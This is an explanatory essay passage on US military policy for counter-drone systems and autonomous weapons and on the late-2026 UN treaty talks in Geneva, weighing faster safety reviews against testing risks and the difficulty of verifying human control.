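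The ExecutiveGov article *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes Hegseth's order of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones. Under the order, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.

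This has some merit, because a base without a working defence can lose people to a cheap drone while officials exchange test documents, and repeating an identical test teaches nothing new. The danger is in how officials decide what counts as the same use. Patriot's radars probably interfered with one another in Iraq because so many stood close together, and a review of one battery would not have revealed that. The order's safety depends on whether officials treat a crowded site, new neighbours or a different enemy as a material change.

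The Pentagon is also building a command to buy and use more autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. If the testing staff does not grow too, each tester will have more systems to examine.

### The talks in Geneva

International rules have advanced more slowly. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. At a review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, members did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, but they gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*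 (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had approved a call for negotiations. The Assembly has more members than the convention and can pass resolutions by majority, but it can't oblige the states that build these weapons to accept a treaty.

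The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. The term "unpredictable" would be hard to apply to air defences. Patriot is predictable in most conditions but not all, and no existing test can certify more than that. Inspectors would struggle to verify even a simpler rule that a person must approve every attack. They can count missiles and measure warheads, but a drone that waits for an operator and one that doesn't may be the same machine with a different setting.
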